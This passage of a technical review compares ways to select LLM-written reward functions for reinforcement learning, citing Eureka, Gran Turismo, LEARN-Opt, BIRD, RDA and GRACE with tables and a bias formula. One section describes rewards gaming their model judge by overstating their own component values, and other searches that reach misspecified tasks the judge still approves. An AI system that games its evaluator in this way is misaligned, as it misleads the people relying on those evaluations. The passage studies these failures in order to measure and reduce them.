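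In a separate test on two tasks, adding the visual analysis to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. The analysis also gives the language model feedback on what went wrong, so these gains may come more from better feedback than from better ranking.

Michel Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, instead have a judge compare policies in pairs. Their agents race in a video game, and the instruction is to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, a language model writes ten rewards, and the system trains policies on five of them, chosen by their trajectory alignment coefficients, which are calculated from the judge's earlier preferences. This filter probably did little, because the coefficient predicted later preferences well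 only after about 100 comparisons, and a whole search made 40.

To judge two agents, the system cuts up to three minutes of driving into 15-second clips. A vision-language model describes matching clips side by side, using the images and the game's data on each frame. A language model then reads all the descriptions and picks the better agent. A Bradley–Terry model, which works on the same principle as Elo ratings, turns the ten judgements in a round into a ranking. A person watches the winner and writes comments for the next round.

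The final test used race results, which played no part in the ranking. Each agent started last in a field of 20. It counted as finishing last if it spent too long in contact with other cars or off the course. The time limits came from the worst of five training runs of GT Sophy, a superhuman agent with a reward that experts had refined over a long time.

| Version of the search | Searches whose agent kept within the limits | Searches whose agent beat GT Sophy |
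|---|---|---|
| Model ranks, person comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, person comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Model ranks, model comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Replacing the person's comments with a model's made a clear difference (10 against 3, p = 0.003). The evidence that the model's ranking helped is much weaker, since 10 against 8 could easily be chance (p = 0.47).

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* describes LEARN-Opt, which has a language model write the measure used to choose among candidates. The model reads a description of the robot and its task, proposes a measurement, and writes code that computes it from recorded states and actions. It does this three times, and the three programs vote on the best candidate. The system writes the programs after the first round of training and then keeps them fixed, so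 a designer can read all the evaluation code before continuing the search.

LEARN-Opt and Eureka each ran ten times on five simulated control tasks, and the final rewards were then retrained with four unseen seeds. Eureka selected rewards using hand-written scores that LEARN-Opt was not given. LEARN-Opt's best reward beat Eureka's best on three tasks and lost on two.

However, the best of the ten was picked using the hand-written scores. Someone without such a score couldn't make that choice and would get a result closer to the average. On average, both systems did worse than the benchmark's own reward on all five tasks.

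### How much selecting on the score adds

ERA-U and ERA-S offer the cleanest comparison because they differ only in how they rank candidates. ERA-U uses a completion rating from Claude Opus 5, while ERA-S uses the benchmark's success flag or reference reward. On each task, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared every search by one method with every search by another, counted the higher benchmark score as a win, and converted the wins into ratings.

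ERA-S, which ranked first, had the highest average score on nine of the 21 tasks. ERA-U, which ranked second, had the highest on three, and the two tied for the lead on another. Selecting on the benchmark's own signals therefore seems to help.

But the benchmark score adds less than other parts of the search do. According to BIRD, ERA-U ranks above every earlier supervised method except REvolve, although it never sees that score. ERA-U's overall rating is also higher than REvolve's, but presumably by too little to separate them. The methods it outranks had a better signal for ranking candidates, but ERA-U wrote, trained and kept its candidates differently.

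This comparison has some limits. The ratings are based on the number of wins, not their size. On Meta-World, the same success flag is used to rank ERA-S's candidates and to grade them, which gives ERA-S an advantage. The benchmark score also partly influenced ERA-U's settings, through the tuning described earlier.

BIRD found RDA's results inconsistent on Assistax and HumanoidBench, though RDA did better than REvolve on HumanoidBench. The researchers suspect that a model can easily judge whether a robot has pressed a button, but not whether it has properly cared for a patient. ERA-U gives its judge data on the simulator's state as well as images, which may help, but nobody has tested that change alone on the care and humanoid tasks.

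LEARN-Opt provides a second comparison. One version of the system uses the hand-written scores instead of the self-written measures and is otherwise unchanged. The table gives averages over ten searches, each tested on four unseen seeds.

| Task and score | Benchmark's reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt, own measures | LEARN-Opt, hand-written score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 6.88 |
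| Hovering: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Four-legged "ant": forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 4.53 |
| Cabinet: share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The hand-written score made a large difference only for hovering and the ant, where it also made the searches much more consistent. For the ant, the standard deviation between searches fell from 2.50 to 0.41. Some of the self-written measures may have been poor and misdirected their searches. The language model also receives the measured values as feedback, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking as well as BIRD's does.

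Together, the two comparisons suggest that a designer can often replace the score with a modest loss in performance, but that the loss varies a lot between tasks.

### The judge becomes the target

Selection optimises for a model's rating just as it does for a success rate, so if the judge tends to overrate some kind of behaviour, the search will favour rewards that produce it.

In RDA, a candidate reward can influence its own grade. The judge receives the frames together with the values of the candidate's reward components, and its prompt tells it to use those values when classifying success. If a reward's hand-contact term is too generous, its value will indicate firm contact when the hands are only near the box. To the extent that the judge relies on these values, selection favours rewards whose components overstate how well their policies perform.

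The numbers also expose the judge to the benchmark's success check. Lee and colleagues' published example rewards call this check and add a large bonus when it passes. When one robot failed to insert a plug, the judge cited the bonus staying at zero as evidence. RDA's success rate is therefore not a fully held-out test, even though RDA never ranks by it directly.

Images can mislead the judge as well. BIRD's vision-language judge scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. People noticed this when they inspected the clips, and the researchers rendered them again. The human raters could mark a clip as impossible to judge, and did so 13 times. A model that has to return a number will return one even when the frames don't show the outcome, so it makes sense to let it abstain.

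BIRD also reports that some task descriptions were inaccurate. These errors are harder to catch because the reward writer, the judge and the human raters all read the same description. The language model writes a reward for the wrong task, the policy learns that task, and the judge approves. In both RDA and ERA-U, the same model writes the rewards and judges the results, so it could also misread an accurate description the same way both times.

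The judge's accuracy may fall as the search finds better policies. BIRD compared completion ratings with benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Human ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.23 on average, whether the policy scored low, medium or high. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as people on low-scoring policies and slightly better on medium ones, but on high-scoring policies its ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42.

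If the judge underrated all good policies equally, their order wouldn't change, but errors that vary from policy to policy make selection in late rounds almost random, because the remaining candidates are similar in quality. BIRD suggests that this could limit how good a policy an unsupervised search can find.

Michel Ma and colleagues measured how often their judge agreed with people who knew the game about which of two agents was better. Two people agreed with each other 79% of the time, and the judge agreed with people 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The judge's agreement was 71% when it had only the game's data and 63% when it had only the video. It evidently relied mostly on the data, so a designer whose simulator can export speeds, contacts and positions should give them to the judge.

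The 74% doesn't show how reliable the judge is under selection. Random mistakes partly cancel out over the ten comparisons in a round, but a consistent mistake, such as overlooking brief collisions, does not. When a model replaced the person who wrote comments, seven of ten searches with the same judge ended with an agent that broke the limits on collisions or leaving the course. The model's comments may be partly responsible, because it was prompted not to call any behaviour good or bad. Whatever the cause, the search didn't correct the problem, which showed up in the counts from the game.

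### Fitting expert demonstrations instead

Another way to rank rewards without the benchmark score is to check them against recordings of an expert. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have a language model write reward code from such recordings, without a description of the task. The search looks for a reward that is high in states the expert visited and low in states from a negative set, which at first comes from a randomly acting policy. Its fitness score is

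$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\log D_r(s)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{negative}}\left[\log\left(1 - D_r(s)\right)\right], \qquad D_r(s) = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $r(s)$ is the reward in state $s$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in that state. $D_r(s)$ is the implied probability that the state came from the expert. The language model receives the states that a reward misclassifies and revises the code.

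Calculating this score doesn't require training a policy, so a reward can't rank higher because it suits one learner or got a lucky seed. The evidence also comes from outside the model that writes the code. But someone has to supply the demonstrations, and the ranking doesn't test whether a policy can learn from the reward.

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 tasks in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds. They had about 1,000 recordings per task, used at most 16 in the search, and held out the rest. With eight expert recordings, the winning rewards perfectly separated expert states from negative ones on the held-out data for every task.

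When policies were trained with PPO, GRACE's reward did as well as the true success signal or better on many tasks. In a task that involves opening a door in a given location, policies succeeded 100% of the time with GRACE's reward and 39% with the true signal. In another, the agent has to open the door that matches a key's colour, and success was 35% with GRACE's reward and 79% with the true signal. PPO could clearly learn that task, so the reward had a problem that its perfect fit to held-out data did not reveal.

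The held-out recordings came from the same expert and random policy as those used in the search, so they could miss the same mistakes. In a task that involved sorting two balls into two rooms, GRACE sometimes wrote a reward for picking up and dropping both balls anywhere. Every successful demonstration includes picking up and dropping both balls, and a random policy rarely does either, so more recordings of the same kind would hardly help to expose this mistake. Sapora and colleagues suggest adding a recording of the mistake, or adding the trained policy's behaviour to the negative examples.

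The success rate showed problems that the held-out recordings didn't because it measures something different. But it also had some influence on the search, because when a reward fitted the recordings but trained a poor policy, the researchers had the language model reshape it.

### When the benchmark score is an independent test

A model's judgement helps as a replacement if the final measure fails differently from the judge. The earlier formulas for the winner's curse can make this precise. Let $q_i$ be the quality of candidate $i$ by the designer's own standard, $J_i$ the judge's rating and $F_i$ the benchmark score, each with its own error:

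$$J_i = q_i + a_i, \qquad F_i = q_i + b_i$$

Suppose quality has standard deviation $t$ and the errors have standard deviations $s_a$ and $s_b$. Both errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, but they have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other. If the search picks the best of $n$ candidates by $J$, the winner's benchmark score is too high by an average of

$$e(n)\,\frac{\rho\, s_a s_b}{\sqrt{t^2 + s_a^2}}$$

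If $\rho$ is zero, the benchmark score is an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality, however many candidates the search tried. In the earlier example of 80 candidates with an average quality of 0.55, $t = 0.10$ and both errors at 0.05, the winner's true quality averages 0.77. Its benchmark score also averages 0.77 if $\rho = 0$, but 0.79 if $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.82 if $\rho = 1$, which is as inflated as if the search had used the benchmark score to pick the winner.

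A noisier judge also picks worse winners. Doubling $s_a$ to 0.10 lowers the winner's quality to 0.72, as in the earlier example. The designer gets a less biased measurement of a somewhat worse reward. That may be worthwhile for someone who has to report how well the reward works, but not for someone who trusts the benchmark score and just wants a good policy. That person can select on the score and use the model's judgement as the final check, since the same formula applies when the two swap roles.

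Whether two measures fail differently depends on the information they use. RDA's alignment rate comes from a different model than its judge, but both models are given the same instruction and views of the same simulated robot, so they could easily make the same mistake. The race limits in Gran Turismo come from exact counts over whole races, while the judge was given descriptions of at most three minutes of driving. The reference reward and a judge given images from a distant camera would probably both have passed the Assistax policy that pressed on a patient's arm with 3 kilonewtons, so neither could have caught the other's mistake.
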